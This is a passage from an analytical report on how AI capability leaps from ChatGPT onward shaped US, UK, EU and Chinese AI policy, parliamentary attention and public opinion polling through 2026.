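The October order went further than the July commitments by using the Defense Production Act to require leading developers to share safety test results with the government (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it probably covered nothing then on the market. Like the pause letter, it was about models that would come after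 GPT-4. The order's sections on privacy, discrimination and workers' rights continued the work of the Blueprint, and unions and civil rights groups had pressed for them.

### How officials explained the order

Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard cloned voices. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media and its effects on young people. According to Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, Biden said they couldn't move "at a normal government pace". At Camp David, Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him more to worry about. The film reached cinemas in July, when the White House was already finishing its deal with the companies, so at most it added to a concern he already had.

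None of the explanations Boak and O'Brien report mentions the open letters. Reed told Politico that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". British ministers had pointed to the scientists' warnings, while Biden's staff mostly talked about what they had seen or heard a machine do.

There is some reason for caution about these accounts. Reed and Zients were promoting an order Biden had just signed, and a president startled by a fake picture of his dog makes a more appealing story than routine policy work. The Oval Office demonstration also took place only because an adviser thought Biden needed to see it. Several people, including former President Obama, were already advising him by then or joined in later, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*.

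International rivalry also played some part. National security officials were preoccupied with Chinese and Russian military AI, while economic officials feared that other countries' rules would stifle American companies. Biden told his cabinet in early October that the rest of the world was looking to America to lead. He signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it was convenient for Vice President Kamala Harris, who was about to attend.

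Domestic politics had also made an executive order more likely. Congress had failed to pass a privacy law in 2022, and Politico's profile suggests that this convinced people in Washington that only the White House could act quickly on technology. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT created a problem when the political stream already favoured presidential action.

### The leap, the warnings or the commercial prize?

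The British government treated the new models mainly as an economic opportunity until prominent people told it that they were also a danger. Its white paper and April funding should already have shown more alarm if ChatGPT or GPT-4 had been enough on its own to cause it. In the United States, the leap in capability seems to have influenced the government more directly. Prabhakar's demonstration probably came before the pause letter and certainly before Hinton spoke out, and it is the earliest event in any of the accounts by Biden's staff.

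But the warnings can't have been enough on their own either. Hawking had used almost the same words in 2014, and the Lords committee had heard about superintelligence but not pursued it. In 2023, by contrast, ministers could try the technology, and the people issuing the warnings included those who had built it. Some of them, like Bengio, had changed their minds because of the new models, so the leap also influenced officials through the experts who advised them. The timing of events therefore can't fully separate the effect of the leap from that of the warnings.

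Competition for investment is the weakest explanation for the timing, because governments had been competing for AI companies since at least 2017. It is much better at explaining why both governments chose summits, institutes, voluntary promises and reporting, all of which left companies free to build what they liked.

In *Between Regulation and Promotion*, a comparison of Britain and Germany after ChatGPT, Busch puts more weight on habit. He argues that governments relied less on rationally weighing their goals than on past experience of regulation and what their political systems made easy, partly because they felt enormous time pressure. Britain fits this well, since it kept its post-Brexit preference for light rules. His argument extends to the White House, where Reed and Biden saw AI as a second chance after social media. Officials may conclude from a leap in capability that they have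 to respond, but learn little from it about how.

Public opinion played little part in this. Pew's first survey to find a clear rise in American concern ended on 6 August, after the summit announcement and the voluntary commitments. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, doubted that voters would much notice the Bletchley summit and wondered whether Sunak was thinking about his legacy and a future in Silicon Valley. Sunak now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, but jobs he took after leaving office are poor evidence of why he acted in 2023. He had made AI a personal priority without first persuading voters that it should be one, and in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview with Elliott (2026), he said he wished he had spoken to the country more about the change that was coming.

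### Did ChatGPT strengthen the companies that made it necessary to act?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, describe ChatGPT's launch and the spread of generative AI as a focusing event that mainly concentrated more power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics. Innovation usually drives the technology stream in such models, but in their version the big companies dominate it. These companies use their control of the technology to influence the other three streams, chiefly for their own benefit, and can warn about a problem, offer the solution and lobby the politicians who choose.

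Much of what happened in 2023 is consistent with AI companies having influenced policy. The White House asked the companies to suggest their own rules, turned the suggestions into commitments, and based the executive order partly on those commitments. British officials stopped seeking access to model weights rather than annoy the companies that owned them. Both governments adopted pre-ChatGPT proposals that companies could accept, such as testing and sharing information, and left out binding certification and strict liability. Altman did ask the Senate to require licences, but critics such as Raji thought licensing would protect the leading companies.

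Other facts fit less well. The reporting rule was compulsory, and Reed, who was in charge of the order, wanted to curb Big Tech's power. He kept a mug on his desk celebrating three of its best-known opponents, all of whom got jobs in the Biden administration. OpenAI and Anthropic were also young companies, though they depended on much larger ones for money and computing power. Technology companies had been close to the White House long before ChatGPT, and Google employees advised the Obama administration. Showing that ChatGPT increased these companies' power would require comparing their influence before and after its release, which is harder than showing that they had a lot of influence in 2023.

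A second paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), extends the argument. Kingdon's policy entrepreneur has a solution ready and waits for a window of opportunity, while a "super" policy entrepreneur works in every stream and at every stage of policymaking. According to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh and his colleagues had expected more clashes between governments and such powerful companies, but found that generative AI had changed the relationship. Britain's experience over the model weights suggests that this is partly because a government needs a developer's cooperation to test its frontier models.

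### How much was left by early 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He could do so alone because Congress had never turned it into law. This also ended the reporting requirement. The American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, continued without the order, and its agreements of August 2024 gave it early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it had about a tenth of the British institute's budget, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

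The British institute survived a change of government in July 2024. According to TIME, it had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three frontier models before their public launch. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among them. The institute often kept its results private and could not force a company to act on them.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change alongside a new deal for Anthropic to help transform public services. Ministers had wanted something similar from the taskforce in April 2023. The headline exaggerates the break, because the institute continued to study whether AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias, although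 Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk.

The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the third summit in the series, in Paris. Labour had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so by July 2025.

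## Did the EU, China and national parliaments change course after ChatGPT?

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so the successive drafts show what legislators planned before the launch and what they added afterwards. The Act is therefore probably the best available test of whether a leap in capability changed a law's content as well as its timing. China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023, while most national parliaments discussed AI more but legislated little.

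### The drafts of the AI Act

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each settle on their own version, and the three then negotiate a final text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based its rules on what people use a system for. For example, software that screens job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would not.

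This approach had trouble with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A model that writes both poems and legal letters has no single use to assess. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, sets out how the treatment of these models changed:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
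| November 2021 | Suggestion from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | Might need its own treatment |
| 2022 | Proposal from France, the next chair | Rules separate from those for other AI systems |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some obligations for providers of general-purpose systems |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Tiered rules for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" |

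The Council's position was already fairly demanding. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system had to meet the high-risk requirements, even if a customer was going to train it further. The Commission could adapt those requirements as the technology and the market changed. The paper attributes the additions by both the Council and Parliament to "the ChatGPT frenzy", but that can't be right for the Council, because member states agreed their position within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and Slovenia had raised the issue a year before the launch.

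ChatGPT is a more plausible cause of Parliament's additions. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls it the first draft to fully account for general-purpose AI. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify risks and to test and document their models, however customers later used them. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, said the aim was to cover the whole chain from developer to finished product. Legislators hoped to catch problems such as language bias early.

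### Did ChatGPT take legislators by surprise?

According to Gstrein and colleagues, the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Critics of the EU say the episode proves that regulators always lag behind the latest product. They say officials had designed a law for single-purpose software and had to rewrite it in a hurry.

Uuk calls this story incomplete. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT, the institute and others told the Commission in a public consultation that its proposal did not address general-purpose AI. In Uuk's view, the gap was already known, and ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore".

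Uuk helped shape these parts of the Act, and his account gives his own organisation some of the credit. But the dates support his main point. They don't refute Gstrein and colleagues, because legislators can know about a problem and still be surprised by how quickly it becomes urgent. The disagreement is about what would have happened without ChatGPT. The Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but mainly through its high-risk uses, as in the Council's text. Dedicated tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable models, entered the drafts only after the launch.

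Kingdon's theory fits this history well, since specialists had identified the problem and begun drafting solutions before an event made it a priority. It is less clear what prompted the specialists. GPT-3 had come out ten months before the Commission's proposal and had shown people in the field that one model could do many jobs. If GPT-3 prompted the warnings of 2021, it started the change even though the public hardly noticed it, and ChatGPT then sped the change up. But the specialists could also have simply read the proposal and noticed the gap.

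### How European companies weakened the rules

The December 2023 deal was milder than Parliament's text. In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) traces the change through drafts, company papers and lobbying records. Large foreign companies such as Google and Microsoft lobbied heavily before June 2023 but gained little. Then smaller European developers, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, began lobbying too. France, Germany and Italy shifted towards the companies' position, and the negotiators dropped many of the stricter obligations.

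Wang argues that these companies succeeded because they had better access to their own governments and because lawmakers found their technical claims more credible. They also appealed to a wish for European technological independence that many officials already shared. ChatGPT therefore seems to have influenced the law in two opposite ways. It strengthened the case for regulating the models, but it probably also made European governments keener to have successful AI companies of their own.

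The thesis overstates the retreat when it describes the result as self-regulation for all but a very few models. By Uuk's account, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers. Several of these measures resemble ones that Brundage and his co-authors proposed in 2020.

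The negotiators reached the deal in a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, only from 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

### New rules, same story

The European Parliament rewrote the rules on general-purpose AI but didn't much change how it talked about AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives in its documents from 2020 to 2024, including whom they portrayed as heroes and who stood to benefit. These narratives stayed largely the same after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, a German research institute unconnected with the Center for AI Safety. Throughout, Parliament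 presented AI as promising and governable, and called for coordinated regulation.

Goldmann's *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* compares 18 European Parliament documents from the same years with 25 from the German Bundestag. She finds, preliminarily, that both parliaments mostly tell "stories of control", in which AI causes problems that policy can manage. The next most common stories were optimistic in the European Parliament and pessimistic in the Bundestag.

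The law could change while the narrative stayed the same because a narrative of control can justify almost any rule. A call in 2020 to restrict face recognition and a call in 2023 to test large language models can both rest on the belief that AI is useful, carries risks and needs European law. ChatGPT changed which systems legislators thought the law should cover, but apparently not their confidence that a law could control them. That confidence may have made it easier to add rules for models to a bill that was already well advanced. The narrative would probably have changed more if legislators had come to share Yudkowsky's view that nobody could control advanced AI. Eighteen documents over five years may also be too few to show a subtler change in tone.

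*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians emphasised defence, Singaporeans innovation and workers' skills, and MEPs ethical governance, while the Swiss said relatively little. Some of the surge in the European Parliament would have happened anyway because the AI Act was going through it, but that explains the surges elsewhere less easily.

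In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) examined how EU policy documents and media articles described the risks of AI around the time of ChatGPT and the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education, and harms from systems operating at scale. These concerns fit general-purpose models better than the single-purpose software of the 2021 proposal, so the risks under discussion may have changed even though the belief in control persisted. They do not report extinction as a main theme. ChatGPT became popular while the Act was being negotiated, so it is hard to tell which influenced the language more.

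### China adds chatbots to its rules for online content

China regulated faster than the EU. Its government published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch and weeks after Baidu released Ernie Bot. The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

The Chinese government had existing rules to build on for recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and for "deep synthesis", meaning realistic artificial media such as deepfakes. The deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release to be a response to it. According to the Stanford AI Index, they required companies to prevent illegal content, verify users' identities and obtain consent before editing biometric features such as faces.

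The measures on generative AI added strict requirements on the source and content of training data. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) treats these measures and the recommender rules as part of the Communist Party's wider effort to control technology that can influence public opinion. ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals probably determined when officials wrote rules for chatbots, but much of the content came from established censorship policy.

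Chinese officials softened the measures considerably between April and July. The draft told companies to "ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of the data", which no company training a model on billions of web pages could guarantee. The final version asked them to take effective steps to improve those qualities. It also concentrated on applications with public implications instead of regulating everything, and emphasized encouraging development more than punishment. *Securing the Future of GenAI* considers the narrower scope the most significant change and sees the result as a compromise between censorship and China's goal, set in its 2017 plan, of leading in AI. Despite their very different political systems, the EU and China both weakened their first post-ChatGPT drafts within months, apparently in part because they feared falling behind.

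### More mentions, few laws

The AI Index counts new AI laws and mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide. Its 2024 edition shows that mentions, which had been growing since 2016, rose by 74% in the year after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 edition covers fewer countries and gives lower totals for mentions (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, 2025; summary on Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* page).

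| Count | Edition | Countries | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in proceedings | 2024 | 80 | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) |
| Mentions in proceedings | 2025 | 75 | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) |
| Laws passed | 2024 | 128 | 39 (2022) | 28 (2023) |
| Laws passed | 2025 | 114 | 30 (2023) | 40 (2024) |

Both editions show mentions growing, but the increase slowed from 74% in the earlier edition to 21% in the later one. Combining their counts would make mentions seem to fall from 2,175 to 1,889.

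The number of laws passed didn't follow the same pattern. In both editions it peaked in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT came out. The fall in 2023 is weak evidence because laws take time to pass, but legislatures also passed fewer in 2024 than in 2022. It's hard to judge the content of the laws from these counts, since the index includes budgets that mention AI in passing. Only two of the 28 laws passed in 2023 were mainly about AI.

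In the US Congress, members proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and passed one. State legislators proposed 150, up from 61, and passed 38. Proposing a bill takes little effort, so the number proposed is better evidence of attention than of intention to regulate.

Congress heard from more company witnesses over the same period. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings related to AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share grew from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%.

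### Who argued about AI in Sweden?

Academics wrote more opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers than politicians did. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Three researchers divided up the pieces and judged whether the main argument of each concerned a short-term risk (such as police relying on biased face recognition), a long-term risk (such as human extinction) or no risk.

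The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023. Pieces about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose more modestly. Over the whole period, 31 pieces dealt with short-term risks, 11 with long-term risks and 32 with neither. Politicians wrote three of the short-term pieces and none of the long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and the academic computer scientists wrote none.

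The sample is small, and newspaper editors decide which opinion pieces to publish. Bruinsma and colleagues also suggest that politicians may have had less reason to write because the EU was handling regulation. Still, the study gives no sign that the extinction warnings of spring 2023 led Swedish politicians to take up the subject in print, as Sunak had done in Britain.

### One speech in sixty

Few parliamentary speeches mention AI, but the share has grown. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

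The true share is probably lower. Chueri and Törnberg used a broad keyword search, which included terms for automation and algorithms, because they planned to remove irrelevant speeches later. Their data also begin after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show how much the launch raised the share. But parliamentary attention was higher three years after the launch than in 2023, when chatbots were new, whereas Downs's cycle would predict a decline.

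Much of the growth came from speeches about work, which rose from 18.0% of AI speeches in 2023 (about 0.2% of all speeches) to 33.8% in 2026 (about 0.6%). This increased attention didn't bring general support for restrictions. Of the responses proposed by legislators who spoke about AI and work, 55.2% were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train people and 2.3% to compensate workers. The radical left usually described AI as a threat to workers, while conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly described it as an opportunity.

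Neither the European Parliament nor China's legislature is among the 33 legislatures, and a count of speeches in the main chamber would have missed most of the work on their rules. The EU settled its rules for general-purpose models largely in negotiations between its institutions, and Chinese officials revised theirs in three months. A few hundred people working on a draft can change AI law even when most legislators are discussing other subjects.

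## Which leaps left public concern where it was?

In August 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew asked the same question again and got 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, after nearly three years of better models (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so Pew could have missed a small change, but not another rise as large as 2023's 14 points.

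Pew's question asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The total also stayed flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report:

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
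|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Republicans and Democrats also moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, the concerned share fell 9 points to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints Pew's analysis. By June 2026, the concerned share was 49% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats, according to Roser.

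New models come out for everyone on the same day, so their releases don't easily explain why one group grew more worried while another grew less worried. Jobs and party politics are more plausible explanations. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and since January 2025 Republicans have had a president who champions the AI industry.

### Worry about extinction fell, then recovered

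Three weeks after GPT-4 came out, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It has repeated the question several times. The releases in the table include o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Leaps since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|
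| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | (first poll) |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | – |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | Preview of o1 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | o3 announced; DeepSeek R1 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | o3 released |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Gold-medal standard in mathematics; GPT-5 |

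YouGov's switch from polling adults to polling only adult citizens probably matters little. Its second poll, on 7–11 April 2023, covered only citizens, asked the questions in a different order and skipped people who thought AI couldn't possibly end humanity, and the result was still 46%. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and most of the later samples have margins of error of about 4 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points between two polls isn't evidence that opinion moved.

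The fall from 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll to the 36% that MarketingProfs reported a year later is too big to dismiss in that way. Americans became less worried about extinction while the models improved. Concern was still only 37% in early March 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It rose to 43% by the end of June (YouGov, 2025) and was 45% the following spring, just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (YouGov, 2026).

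The rise in spring 2025 is the only one in the series that might fit a model release, since OpenAI made o3 available in April. But in late May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and his warning was widely reported. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively went from 40% in March to 41% in April and 47% in June. Most of that increase came after the April poll, so it fits Amodei's warning at least as well as the release of o3.

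YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures by political group. It reported in September 2026 that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, overall concern was probably above its 2023 level by then. Another September poll, covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found concerns about AI "rising quickly".

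### GPT-3 and AlphaFold

Two of the biggest technical steps before ChatGPT came in 2020. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June. In November, DeepMind's AlphaFold won a blind contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem biologists had been working on for fifty years. Its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

Nobody can say exactly what either did to American opinion. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and Pew's series starts only in November 2021. The best substitute is YouGov's polling in Britain, where the share of people who named robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction barely rose between 2016 and early 2022, so neither system can have made many people there fear that outcome.

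GPT-3 drew little public attention, though it may have helped specialists notice in 2021 that the EU's draft law had no rules for general-purpose models. AlphaFold became famous later, and in October 2024 two of its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which gave newspapers a reason to explain it. Pew's figure for public concern was 51% two months before the prize and 50% eight months after. This is unsurprising, because a tool that helps biologists design medicines sounds like good news.

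### Reasoning models

OpenAI gave paying subscribers a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. Both were much better than earlier models at mathematics, programming and science, but someone using o1 for a simple task such as drafting an email might have noticed only that it was slower. The two YouGov polls closest to these dates found concern about extinction at its lowest, and Pew's figure didn't rise either.

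These models seem to have mattered more to people who work on AI policy. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an August 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the debate about regulation and preparing for AGI would have been "vastly different" without GPT-4, o1 and o3. It doesn't name a decision that the reasoning models changed. In the best-known American decision of those months, President Trump loosened AI regulation by revoking Biden's order a month after OpenAI announced o3. He had promised to do that during the campaign, so the models had little to do with it.

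### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. This release did get the public's attention. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if good models could be made this cheaply.

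American politicians treated R1 mainly as a sign that China was catching up. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, and members of Congress proposed banning it from government devices, as they had done with TikTok. These measures addressed a Chinese company's handling of data and would not have restricted an equally capable American model.

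Concern about extinction was 36% seven weeks before R1's release and 37% about six weeks after it. A brief scare in late January could have faded before the second poll, but R1 had no lasting effect on this concern.

It is also hard to show that R1 redirected American policy. Trump ordered an AI action plan on 23 January, before the stock market fell. The White House published the plan on 23 July, under a title that began "Winning the Race". According to CSET, the Georgetown research center, it set out a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI. R1 made that goal more urgent, much as AlphaGo had done for South Korea, but the administration had already chosen it.

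### Mathematics

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

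The Riemann proof is too recent to appear in Pew's or YouGov's series. Pew's figure barely changed after the earlier results, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later. Those results are also hard to connect with any government decision. The White House published its action plan within days of the olympiad results, but officials had been working on it since the winter.

Many Americans may not have updated their view of what AI can do. In March 2025, 60% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. A year later 54% said this, and the share who thought AI was already more intelligent had gone from 13% to 10%. Both changes are close to the margin of error, but neither share surged.

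In the spring 2026 poll, only 26% thought AI was better than professionals at scientific research, while 39% thought it was worse. Just 28% expected it to be better in ten years' time. Matt Clifford had told British MPs that GPT-4 mattered mainly as a sign of what its successors would do. Most of these respondents apparently didn't extend the trend, and someone who doesn't has little reason to see a proof about prime numbers as a sign of what later systems will do.

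### Did GPT-5 reassure officials?

If impressive models make people more worried, a disappointing one could make them less so. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is the best test of this. Altman had promised even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence. Within days Axios' *AI+* (2025) wrote that the model had "landed with a thud", despite strong test scores. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer was faulty, usage limits annoyed people, and many disliked the model's new personality. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things".

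Transformer argued that GPT-5's launch could undo much of what earlier releases had done to make policymakers take AI seriously. GPT-5 continued the trend set by earlier models in the length of tasks they could complete, which is how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress. But people expected a new version number to mean a much bigger model, and GPT-5 was a refinement, so they concluded that progress was stalling.

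Transformer's main evidence was remarks by David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI. Shortly after GPT-5 came out, Sacks said the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI", with the leading models performing about equally well, and that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covered his remarks on 11 August, four days after the launch.

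Sacks was hardly worried before GPT-5. He and two others wrote the action plan, which came out two weeks before the launch, and GPT-5 probably gave him a better argument for a position he already held. Transformer predicted that other officials would relax, but it named no policy that anyone had dropped or weakened as a result.

GPT-5 may have slightly reassured the public. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a positive effect on society rose from 26% in June to 32% in the poll YouGov (2025) ran on 8–11 August. That rise is about the largest that sampling error could produce. Any effect on fear of extinction had disappeared by the following spring, when that fear was slightly higher than before GPT-5.

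The episode suggests that officials and journalists respond to how big a leap looks, which can differ a lot from how big it is. OpenAI's policy of gradual releases may make leaps look smaller. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this policy gave people and institutions time to adjust. If he was right, a company that releases every improvement as soon as it is ready might never startle anyone.

### Why didn't people worry more?

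Lack of access is an obvious explanation for why GPT-3, AlphaFold and the mathematical results didn't raise public concern, and some polling supports it. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. But young people were also twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned, and presumably used AI more, so age may account for some of the gap. Lack of access can't explain why DeepSeek R1 didn't raise concern, because anyone could try it for free. By June 2025, people who used AI every week were also more likely to expect it to have a positive effect on society (51%) than a negative one (27%).

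Some leaps may have caused little alarm because the skills involved were too specialised. That could explain the response to advances in predicting protein shapes and in number theory. Passing the bar exam is also a specialised skill, but it made headlines for GPT-4, perhaps because people know what lawyers do and many have hired one. Specialisation doesn't explain why R1 and GPT-5 caused so little alarm, since both could help with everyday tasks such as homework and letters.

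In DeepSeek's case, talk of a race with China probably drew attention away from the dangers of the technology itself. Such talk can't explain the response to AlphaFold or the olympiad, because few people saw those as national contests.

Concern about AI still had room to grow after the end of 2023, although Pew's total looks as if everyone inclined to worry was already worried by then. Concern among under-30s rose by 16 points in two years, and YouGov's extinction figure fell before it recovered. By March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the same poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56%.

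The best-supported explanation is that people saw little in these leaps that affected them personally. In spring 2026, 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. YouGov has also asked workers whether they worry about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. About 35% said yes in July 2023, and between 34% and 36% did in March 2024, August 2024, June 2025 and spring 2026. The share may have dipped in late 2024, when MarketingProfs reported that 72% weren't concerned, but it had not risen over those three years of releases. Concern rose most among young adults, many of whom are looking for their first proper job.

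However, personal stakes don't explain why fear of extinction rose in Britain in the spring of 2023, when AI had barely changed most people's lives. That spring, Hinton and hundreds of other experts were telling newspapers that AI could kill everyone. No later leap up to early 2026 came with warnings on that scale. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had far more signatures, but it wasn't about any particular model.

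### Concern without salience

Even people who expect the worst from AI rarely treat it as a political priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

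By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably end the human race and ranked it among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers approximate, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely to call AI a top issue.

A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and healthcare but still care about AI and want it regulated. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Many people may also not mean very much by their answers about extinction. In April 2023, more Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending for any reason (43%), which is illogical. YouGov thinks that mentioning a specific cause leads people to say they are worried. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was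 at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

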